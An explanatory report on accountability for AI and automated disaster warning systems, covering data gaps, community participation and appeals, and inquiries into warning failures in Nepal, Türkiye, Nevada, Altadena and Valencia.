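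Many damage maps also depend on a list of building outlines, and a house that is missing from the list gets no grade. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) checked seven global datasets in 135 places. Three list building outlines, and four map the ground as a grid. The grid maps were less accurate where buildings were scattered, as rural homes often are, than where they stood close together. One grid map had the best detection score on a grid of 100-metre squares but showed nearly three times the true building area. The study left out buildings under 20 square metres to avoid drawing errors, which is reasonable for a benchmark but means that a shelter of four metres by four would not count in the results.

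It may also matter where people label, build and test these systems. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a review in which no method, old or new, was strongly robust across regions. A vendor's score from Florida is therefore weak evidence of how well its system would work in a town in Mozambique.

### Missing from the data and out of reach

Delivering alerts by phone can also leave people out. In *Human-Centred Technology Design in Humanitarian Action* (2025), CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language and communication in crises, estimates that northeast Nigeria has active mobile voice subscriptions equal to 69% of its population and internet connections equal to 53%. In Borno, the state with the lowest figures, they are 60% and 46%. Men are more likely than women to own a phone. CLEAR Global divided subscription counts by a population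 projected from the 2006 census. Some people hold two SIM cards and others borrow a neighbour's handset, so the share of people a text message would reach is uncertain. Alerts in a single language, as in Nepal, exclude more people.

Kevin Blanchard, a policy specialist in disaster risk reduction, argues in *AI in disaster risk reduction* that the people most at risk are first missing from the data and then unable to use the services that the data support. He calls this "double exclusion". His examples include residents of informal settlements, undocumented migrants, nomadic communities, people with disabilities, and gender and sexual minorities. He wants agencies to check who is missing from the data before they rely on AI output, keep a non-digital route to every service, involve marginalised people in design and review, and give everyone a clear way to question decisions and seek redress.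 He does not want agencies to reject AI.

Blanchard gives no figures, and none of the studies above followed the same households through both stages. The overlap between the two gaps affects how many more households a complete register would help. Suppose a scheme is meant to text cash notices to 1,000 households, of which 200 are missing from the register and 300 have no phone. Completing the register would bring in 200 more households if all the missing ones own phones. If none of them do, the agency could spend its whole inclusion budget on better data without paying any more families.

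The three kinds of error also differ in what an overseer could notice from a desk.

| Error | Example | What the overseer sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A house has no outline in the database | An empty patch of map | A survey on foot |
| Model | A cracked house in an intact street gets the label "intact" | A confident label, and perhaps a picture that contradicts it | Separate error rates for isolated buildings |
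| Delivery | A warning goes to a family with no working phone | A message marked "sent" | A call or visit to a sample of households |

A resident of the street could spot all three, which is a practical reason to involve residents, apart from any right they have to be heard.

### Who holds the decision

"Involving" people can mean very little. CLEAR Global's main guide to human-centred technology design defines five levels of participation by who has the power to decide. The last column of the table applies these levels to the fictional river town.

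| Level | What happens | Who decides | River town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The organisation tells people its plans | The organisation | A leaflet explains the phone alert |
| Consultation | It asks for their views | The organisation | Residents comment on the evacuation ranking |
| Collaboration | People help to carry out the plan | The organisation | Volunteers correct the housing register |
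| Co-creation | Both sides develop the solution | Both, equally | The ranking needs the consent of council and residents |
| Empowerment | Affected people lead and manage the work | Affected people | A residents' board runs the aid scheme |

The organisation keeps the final decision at each of the first three levels. A town could go from handing out leaflets to recruiting a hundred volunteers without giving up any power. The public meeting on evacuation thresholds would be consultation, since only councillors vote. CLEAR Global's *Participatory approaches to humanitarian technology* adds that consultation can become "extractive" if people give their time and views and never hear what came of them. It says the usual role of affected people is to give feedback after others have made most of the design decisions.

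In January 2025 CLEAR Global held discussions and workshops with 159 people in two states of northeast Nigeria, where armed conflict had lasted 14 years. CLEAR Global reports that participants trusted aid organisations that had worked with them for a decade, but would not trust unfamiliar organisations or private companies. They wanted to hear about a tool's risks as well as its benefits, preferably face to face and in their own languages, and to take part in the decision. Before using a tool, they also wanted to know that community leaders approved of it.

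Respondents may have been polite about aid organisations because one of them was asking the questions. The conditions respondents set can also conflict with inclusion. Community leaders in the area are usually men, and the main guide warns that some give relatives and friends better access to aid. Most users could come to trust a tool because a leader approved it, even though the women who most needed changes to it had said nothing.

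Trust is also a weak sign of informed agreement. Many participants said they would accept AI, but most did not know about its privacy risks. All participants, including leaders, said they did not know what to ask an organisation about data protection before agreeing to a tool.

### Change, refuse or appeal

Even a well-run consultation may leave a family with no remedy when the software later decides their case wrongly. A practical test is whether people could have changed, refused or appealed the decision.

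Communities often have little power to change the technology that organisations use. CLEAR Global's *How to hold organizations accountable for their use of digital technology* (2026), a guide written for communities, says they may question a technology, ask for changes or reject it, but warns that the funding, tool, platform and data-sharing agreements may all be settled before anyone consults them. In that case, they can expect to learn what the organisation has decided and why, and to have a say in making the tool safe. Kemp and Haykowska, who describe the small study behind the guide, call community consultation "cursory at best". Their informants were mainly civil society practitioners, so the study shows what people in the field consider normal but cannot measure how often consultation is cursory.

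People can formally refuse consent to the use of their data, but Kemp and Haykowska found that they may see consent as a condition of assistance, which makes it hard for a hungry family to refuse. The aid sector's common data protection standards, like the GDPR, also let an organisation process some data without consent. Those who do refuse may be missing from the data that guide later decisions, which would place them among the people Blanchard is worried about.

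Appeals offer people the most. Under the standards that most international aid organisations apply, a person can ask for a human to review a decision that a computer made about them alone. The community guide explains how to complain to the organisation first, and then to its head office, its donor or a data protection authority. It says that nobody may lose aid for complaining, and recommends complaining as a group, partly because this makes individuals less visible. This is sensible, because Kemp and Haykowska report that women, young people and displaced people often keep quiet for fear of a backlash.

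How far an appeal gets depends on who hears it. The Sphere standards, the aid sector's main code of quality, are not law and work mostly through an organisation's reputation. In Kenya, the data protection commissioner investigates complaints, and penalties include fines and compensation. Colombia's regulator takes a case only if the organisation has failed to give a satisfactory answer within 15 days, which is a long time for a family without food to wait before the regulator starts work.

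None of this fits the Burkina Faso rankings well. A family in a commune that an index ranks 300th never receives a rejection. The computer has made no decision about that family, and an official has probably signed the budget, so the right to human review does not apply. To challenge the result, the family would have to discover that the index exists, learn that another method ranks its commune near the top, and find a body able to move the money. An agency could make this easier by publishing each commune's rank under both methods. It could also give written reasons whenever it turns down a commune that either method ranks in the top 20. This is feasible, since the agency would have to write at most 40 sets of reasons.

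Even if affected people had full control of a scheme, they would still need a way to appeal decisions. If a residents' board ran the river town's aid scheme, the board would rank households, and a family at the bottom of its list would need somebody outside the board to complain to.

### When there is no time to ask

Emergency managers can object that consultation takes weeks when people trapped under rubble may have only hours to live. CLEAR Global largely accepts this for sudden disasters. According to its main guide, life-saving work comes first after an earthquake, and participation may at first mean only giving people information. CLEAR Global wants organisations to move to higher levels of participation as the situation settles down.

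Its answer is that most participation should take place before a disaster. Organisations can design and test tools with communities, translate messages into the languages they are likely to need, and prepare consent forms and risk assessments that staff can adapt quickly. This is convincing for choosing an index, which nobody should do during a flood. The river town could compare two evacuation rankings in the spring, walk the low-lying streets with residents to look for households missing from the rankings, and vote on the result before the autumn rain.

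Agreeing on an index's weights in advance works less well for people who have not arrived yet. Burkina Faso had about 50,000 internally displaced people in January 2019 and 1.8 million in December 2022. If officials had agreed on weights with every commune in 2018, most of those people would have had no say as displaced people, even though displacement became one of the main things to measure. An agreed index therefore needs both an expiry date and a condition for reopening it, such as a doubling of the displaced population.

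The town also needs some way to correct the list on the night of a flood. If a resident calls to say that her mother cannot manage the stairs, a clerk with authority to change the list can add that missing fact in a minute or two. If fifty people call at once, the clerk will have to take some of them at their word. After the water has gone down, the town can check the claims and explain the order in which it sent help.

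## Inquiries into warnings that failed

When a warning fails and people die, parliaments, courts, hired reviewers and reporters investigate. They have different powers and get different answers. Five recent failures show how much each can find out. The systems involved were mostly river gauges with fixed thresholds, mapping tools and phone messages, and little of the software was AI. In some cases, people caused the longest delays.

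### Nepal, 26 August 2026

The Bhotekoshi flood killed thousands of people along a river that runs from Tibet into Nepal. On 3 December 2026 the government declared 3,915 missing people dead. With 1,451 confirmed deaths, this brings Nepal's toll to 5,366 (IANS, *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods*, 2026). China has reported another 43 dead and 519 missing on its side of the border (ABC News, *Nepal declares thousands missing in August floods dead, clearing way for closure*, 2026).

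The Bhotekoshi flood began with what looked like a small earthquake. Rock and ice had apparently collapsed high in the mountains and turned into a wall of debris and water. The timeline below combines press reports with the findings of Nepal's Flood Forecasting Division, as summarised in *How the Bhotekoshi flood unfolded over 10 hours* (DC, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:37 a.m. | Instruments record a magnitude 4.4 tremor |
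| 8:40 | An upstream gauge sends its last reading, a calm 1.62 metres |
| 8:44 | A camera films the debris destroying a Chinese border post |
| 9:00–9:05 | The forecasters learn of the flood |
| 9:10 | Callers warn a head teacher downstream |
| 9:15–9:16 | The forecasters send their first mass text, by their own account |
| About 9:20 | The flood reaches the school, and the gauge at Betrawati stops |
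| 9:35 | The first texts go out, by the prime minister's account |
| 11:20–11:26 | A gauge passes its danger level for the first time |
| 4:00 p.m. | The flood peaks at Devghat, the last gauge on the river |

The gauges worked as designed, but they were designed for a different kind of flood. They report the river's height every ten minutes, and an alert goes out when it exceeds a preset level. Devesh Belbase, a water policy expert, explains in Nepali Times' *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system* that the flood destroyed the upper gauges while they were still showing normal levels. Even at Devghat, the water peaked at 6.57 metres, below the amber warning level of 7.3. Going by the gauge record alone, the deadliest flood in Nepal's recent history ended up the size of one that comes every two or three years.

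After a district official phoned to alert them, the forecasters sent 679,295 texts to four districts. The state's warning therefore depended on someone making a phone call, as did the informal warnings that many survivors credit.

Accounts differ on whether the texts were sent at 9:15 or at 9:35, the time the prime minister gave Parliament. The flood covered the 36 kilometres from the border to Betrawati in roughly 40 minutes, according to Online Khabar's *Rasuwa flood raises questions over Nepal’s early warning system*, so it arrived at about 9:20. A text sent at 9:15 would have given people there five minutes' warning, while one sent at 9:35 would have come 15 minutes after the water. Both times could be right if the agency sent several batches, since all five residents interviewed for Online Khabar's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* had received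 the same message three times. Another resident received the 9:35 message at 9:54, together with the flood. The two phone companies' delivery logs could presumably show when the texts were sent and received.

The wording caused a separate problem. The message said that a large flood had entered the river from Tibet and asked people on the banks to "remain in a safe location with high alert". It didn't say how large the flood was, when it would arrive or where to go. It was sent only in Nepali, although the valley is on a major trekking route. The people declared dead include 623 foreigners, but nobody has shown how many of them received the message or would have survived if they had understood it.

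The forecasting agency concludes in its own report that its timely warnings saved many lives, according to Online Khabar. Belbase agrees, citing a school principal in Bidur who evacuated 1,643 students. The article on community warnings seems to describe the same evacuation, but it puts the number of students at about 900 and reports that the head teacher acted on phone calls at 9:10, before any text had gone out. The school is therefore weak evidence that the texts saved lives, though they may well have done so farther downstream, where the water took hours to arrive.

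The evidence for community warnings is also incomplete because it comes from survivors. Families whose neighbours called too late or not at all are less likely to have survived to speak to reporters. Bhuwan KC, a communication researcher, observed that the upper half of the valley had no information. Informal calls clearly worked better than the official system at the school, but no one has measured how often that was true along the whole river.

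### Nobody ordered people to leave

Nepal's forecasters can issue warnings but cannot order an evacuation. Binod Parajuli, who heads the flood forecasting section, said they didn't know the scale of the flood when they sent the texts and could not have ordered anyone out even if they had. Disaster committees at district, provincial and national level can legally relocate people from unsafe places, but this power is meant for resettling riverside communities before a disaster. No agency appears to have used it that morning.

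No law requires a given forecast to lead to a given action, either. On the morning of the flood, the districts in its path were already under an orange alert, which is common during the monsoon. Belbase points out that the alert assigned no precise duties to district officers, school principals, hydropower operators or bus companies. Officials therefore had no rule for acting on the alert, and residents had been getting flood texts for years without anything happening afterwards.

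Earlier reviews had identified much of this. A 2022 study of a rainfall disaster that killed 120 people found that the forecast had been accurate but had not included instructions on what to do, and it called for binding procedures. In July 2025 a smaller flood came down the same gorge. Officials left a local committee's report on that flood in a drawer, according to Online Khabar. A few months before the 2026 flood, another study recommended cell broadcast, which can send alerts in several languages to every phone in an area within about ten seconds. The study estimated the cost at $1.75–3 million, and the government had not bought the technology. The government also had not implemented a communications plan drafted after the 2015 earthquake, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Bhotekoshi floods expose gaps in Nepal’s emergency communications* (2026).

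In this case, AI was used mainly after the flood, so it would be wrong to blame an algorithm for the failed warning. *Nepal’s high-tech disaster response meets low-tech reality* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reports that state agencies used AI with drones and digital maps to coordinate the response, while rescuers lacked specialised equipment.

### What Nepal's inquiries are asking

A week after the flood, Prime Minister Balendra Shah defended the government in Parliament and answered criticism of the warnings, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PM Shah addresses five queries over government’s handling of Bhotekoshi floods* (2026). In Bovens's terms, this exchange was explanation and questioning. The inquiries that followed have mostly covered subjects other than the warnings.

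A parliamentary subcommittee produced a report in just over three weeks, but it covered economic damage and climate finance, according to Online Khabar. In mid-September the energy ministry appointed seven experts and gave them two months. The Sentinel's *Nepal forms 7-member committee to determine origin, cause, sequence of events* describes their task as establishing what happened and how to protect hydropower plants. On 6 October the panel was still debating what to call the disaster, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s disaster panel is debating what to call the Bhotekoshi floods* (2026). The panel appears not to have published a report by early December.

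Belbase, who leads the panel, has already argued in print that the texts saved lives and that Nepal needs fixed duties for each alert level. The chair is therefore well informed but has already taken a position on whether the warnings worked. Online Khabar also reports the formation of a special parliamentary committee on both the disaster and climate change in the Himalayas. That committee may be better placed to ask why no one ordered an evacuation.

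In October the government changed the law so that it could declare missing people dead after 45 days, and the disaster authority published lists of names and invited objections. Relatives can now get the death certificates they need to claim compensation and inherit property, even if no official or agency has been found at fault.

### A company's miss and a public agency's false alarm

Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye are a clearer case of software failure. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m., and a second large earthquake followed in the early afternoon. More than 50,000 people died in the country. Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect shaking, estimates the magnitude and sends alerts without a person's approval. Its stronger alert sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while the weaker one is an ordinary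 notification, which is of little use to someone asleep.

During the first earthquake, the system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. The actual magnitude was 7.8, which means the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. Because of that error, the system sent only 469 of the loud alerts, although about 10 million people were close enough to have received one, some with as much as 35 seconds' notice. Around half a million people got the weaker alert. The delivery system worked correctly given the estimate, so the fault was in the model that produced it.

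In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system had performed well, but the BBC's reporters could not find anyone who had received a warning before the first earthquake. The figures came out in July 2025, when Google researchers published an analysis in the journal *Science* and the company acknowledged the failure. The researchers had changed the detection algorithm and rerun it on data from the first earthquake, and the new version would have sent 10 million loud alerts. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the developers knew which earthquake the new version had to detect. It still needs to be tested on a large earthquake they did not use.

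ShakeAlert had the opposite failure in December 2025, when it issued a false warning for Nevada. USGS published preliminary findings on the cause the next month. Google took almost two and a half years to publish a comparable account of a much more serious error.

| | Google, Türkiye | USGS, Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Far too low a magnitude | An earthquake that did not exist |
| Time until a technical explanation | About 29 months | Less than two months |
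| What it disclosed | Estimated magnitudes, numbers of alerts and a rerun with the new algorithm | The stations at fault, the causes and the weakness of the safeguards |
| Who asked | Reporters and outside scientists | Members of Congress, the press and the public |

Public ownership probably explains part of the difference, since Congress can question USGS and decides its budget. But false alarms are also easier for the public to notice than missed warnings. Everyone in San Francisco who got the alert to take cover knew within a minute that there had been no shaking. A family in Türkiye that got no alert could not know whether the system had failed, their phone had been off or they had been too close to the epicentre for a warning. The public therefore can't identify missed warnings unless the operator publishes its numbers. A government that relies on a company's alerts could ask for those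 numbers within a fixed number of weeks after every large earthquake.

### West Altadena

The Eaton fire started in the hills above Altadena, in Los Angeles County, shortly after 6 p.m. on 7 January 2025. Within about an hour and a quarter, the county ordered people east of Lake Avenue, one of the town's main roads, to leave. The order for the western side came at about 3:25 the next morning, nine hours after the fire had started. The fire killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue.

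The county hired a consultancy, the McChrystal Group, which published its review in September 2025. The review found outdated policies, too few emergency staff and confusion over which agency was responsible for evacuation decisions. It also reported that around midnight a member of the fire department's staff suggested evacuating the foothills farther west, and that the commanders did not act on the suggestion. On this account, someone saw the danger more than three hours before the evacuation order. The failure was in how that person's advice was handled, which better fire-prediction software would not necessarily have changed.

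The consultants did not set out to assign blame, which may have made staff more willing to talk. It also left unanswered the question residents cared about most, which was who had decided to leave the western zones out and why. In February 2026 California's attorney general, who can demand evidence that consultants can only request, opened a civil rights investigation into the response in west Altadena, where many Black families live.

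Software did fail in a separate incident that week. On 9 January the county meant to send an evacuation warning to an area near a new fire, but the warning went to nearly 10 million people across the county. According to the vendor's explanation, cited in a later congressional report, the operator had marked the correct area but the system had not saved it, probably because of a network fault. This delivery error in ordinary alerting software was unrelated to the late order in Altadena, though residents who experienced both within three days could understandably have seen them as failures of the same system.

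### Valencia's phone alert

The forecast for Valencia was good. Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, early on 29 October 2024. The regional government could send an alert to every phone in the province, but did not send one until 8:11 p.m., more than twelve hours later. By then floodwater had swept through several towns. More than 220 people died in the province.

A local judge opened a criminal investigation and, in March 2025, placed the region's former minister for emergencies and the minister's former deputy under formal investigation. She considered the alert late and wrong in content, because it told people to avoid travelling but didn't tell them to go upstairs or stay out of basements and garages, where many of the victims died. The regional government argued in its defence that the national river authority had sent it no updates on the most dangerous ravine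 for about two and a half hours that afternoon. Both claims could be partly true. The body judging the officials would then have to decide whether they needed another measurement before acting, when they already had a red warning and a meeting in progress.

The regional president, who had spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant lunch, announced his resignation in November 2025 after a year of protests. Public pressure led to his resignation, which is the most visible consequence in any of the five cases. At the end of 2025 the criminal investigation was still open, and nobody had been convicted.

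### Where each warning broke down

The same complaint, that the warning came too late, covers faults that need very different repairs.

| Case | Sensors or model | Delivery | Human judgement | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | Gauges did not recognise the flood before it destroyed them | Some texts late, all in Nepali and without local instructions | No agency appears to have ordered an evacuation | Forecasters had no power to order one, and no rule tied forecasts to action |
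| Türkiye | Magnitude far too low | Followed the wrong estimate | No person reviewed the alerts | Not the cause |
| ShakeAlert | False signals passed the checks | Worked, and so spread the error | Designers had set safeguards that were too weak | Not the cause |
| West Altadena | Not the main cause | Not the main cause | Commanders did not act on a suggestion to evacuate | Unclear who was responsible |
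| Valencia | The forecast was good, but river data are in dispute | Worked once officials used it, with poor instructions | Officials sent the alert late | The region had the power |

A better model would have helped most in Türkiye. In Valencia and west Altadena, officials might have hesitated even with an earlier forecast. Nepal needed improvements in every column of the table, so buying cell broadcast alone would not be enough, because it would only deliver a vague message faster.

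### What officials could have known at 8:50

Investigators know that a disaster followed, which makes the early signs look clearer than they were. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) counts the delay from the tremor at 8:37. The University of Manchester's *Himalayan hazards are becoming more complex* (2026) cautions that authorities could not simply have acted on that signal, because it looked like a small earthquake. If the region had 50 such tremors a year and only one every twenty years was a collapse, a rule that sent everyone uphill after each tremor would cause 999 false alarms for every real disaster.

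The missing gauge reading at 8:50 was a better clue. A rule that treated a missing reading soon after a tremor as an emergency could have started the warning 25 minutes before the first texts. The number of false alarms would depend on how often gauges fail for ordinary reasons, which the agency could find out from its own records. Waiting for a second gauge to stop reporting would reduce false alarms but use up most of the time gained. According to Belbase, the next gauge was 15 kilometres downstream. At the flood's average speed, the water would have reached it at about 9:00, and its missing report might not have shown up until 9:10.

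Belbase proposes triggering an alarm when a river rises unusually fast. This would have raised an alarm at Devghat, where the water stayed below the warning height. It would have helped little in the upper valley, where the gauges were gone before they could record a rise, or at Malekhu, where the river rose almost four metres between two readings and passed the danger level anyway.

It is fair to say in defence of the people on duty that morning that the danger is clearer in hindsight, but this is a much weaker defence of decisions made in the thirteen months before. The July 2025 flood had shown that sudden floods could come down this gorge from Tibet. Nepal and China agreed in principle afterwards to share real-time data, but they had signed no formal agreement when the next flood came. An inquiry into those months would have to guess less about what officials could have foreseen.

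### The warnings nobody investigates

Inquiries also give a distorted picture of warning systems, because they rarely examine successes. In an earlier flood in Nepal, around 20,000 people left in time after river sensors detected high water, according to DW. Karki reports that local charities credited government texts with saving hundreds of lives on the Babai river, and ThePrint describes evacuations after text alerts in Kailali district in 2020. Mass texts in Nepal seem to work reasonably well on rivers that rise slowly enough to give people hours to leave, though anyone who studied only the events of August 2026 might conclude that they don't work.

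These successes are less certain than the failures because no one took evidence or checked the numbers. Some of the claims come from organisations that helped with the warnings or the response. Agencies and charities have reasons to remember floods that were handled well, while courts and reporters have reasons to look at failures.

A council could correct for both by choosing some cases at random. The river town's auditor might review ten nights of heavy rain each year and ask the same questions about each. Most of those nights would be uneventful, but the review could find a fault before it killed somebody, for example by examining a night when the software missed a flood and everyone got out because a neighbour called.

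### Which forum gets an answer

Courts have the strongest powers. The judge in Valencia can summon officials and obtain phone records, and a trial could end in punishment. But a criminal court has to decide whether particular people committed a crime, and the L'Aquila case took more than six years to reach a final ruling. Officials who may face prison also have good reason to say as little as possible about what went wrong.

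Hired reviewers can look at the whole system and usually finish sooner, as the McChrystal Group did in Los Angeles. But the agency under review often pays them and sets their questions, so it may leave out the most uncomfortable one. Legislators can ask anything, though an agency may answer only in part, as USGS did in its preliminary findings. Reporters can't compel anyone to answer, but the BBC kept asking about Google's alerts when no public body appeared to be doing so.

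Aviation separates learning from punishment because the two conflict. A permanent body investigates the causes of an accident without assigning blame, and the courts decide liability separately. Disaster warnings could have a similar investigator, with a legal right to obtain logs from agencies, phone networks and software companies. It would need to publish its findings by a fixed date and report a year later on which recommendations the government had carried out. Before August 2026, nobody in Nepal had the job of asking why the 2022 study and the report on the 2025 flood were still awaiting action.
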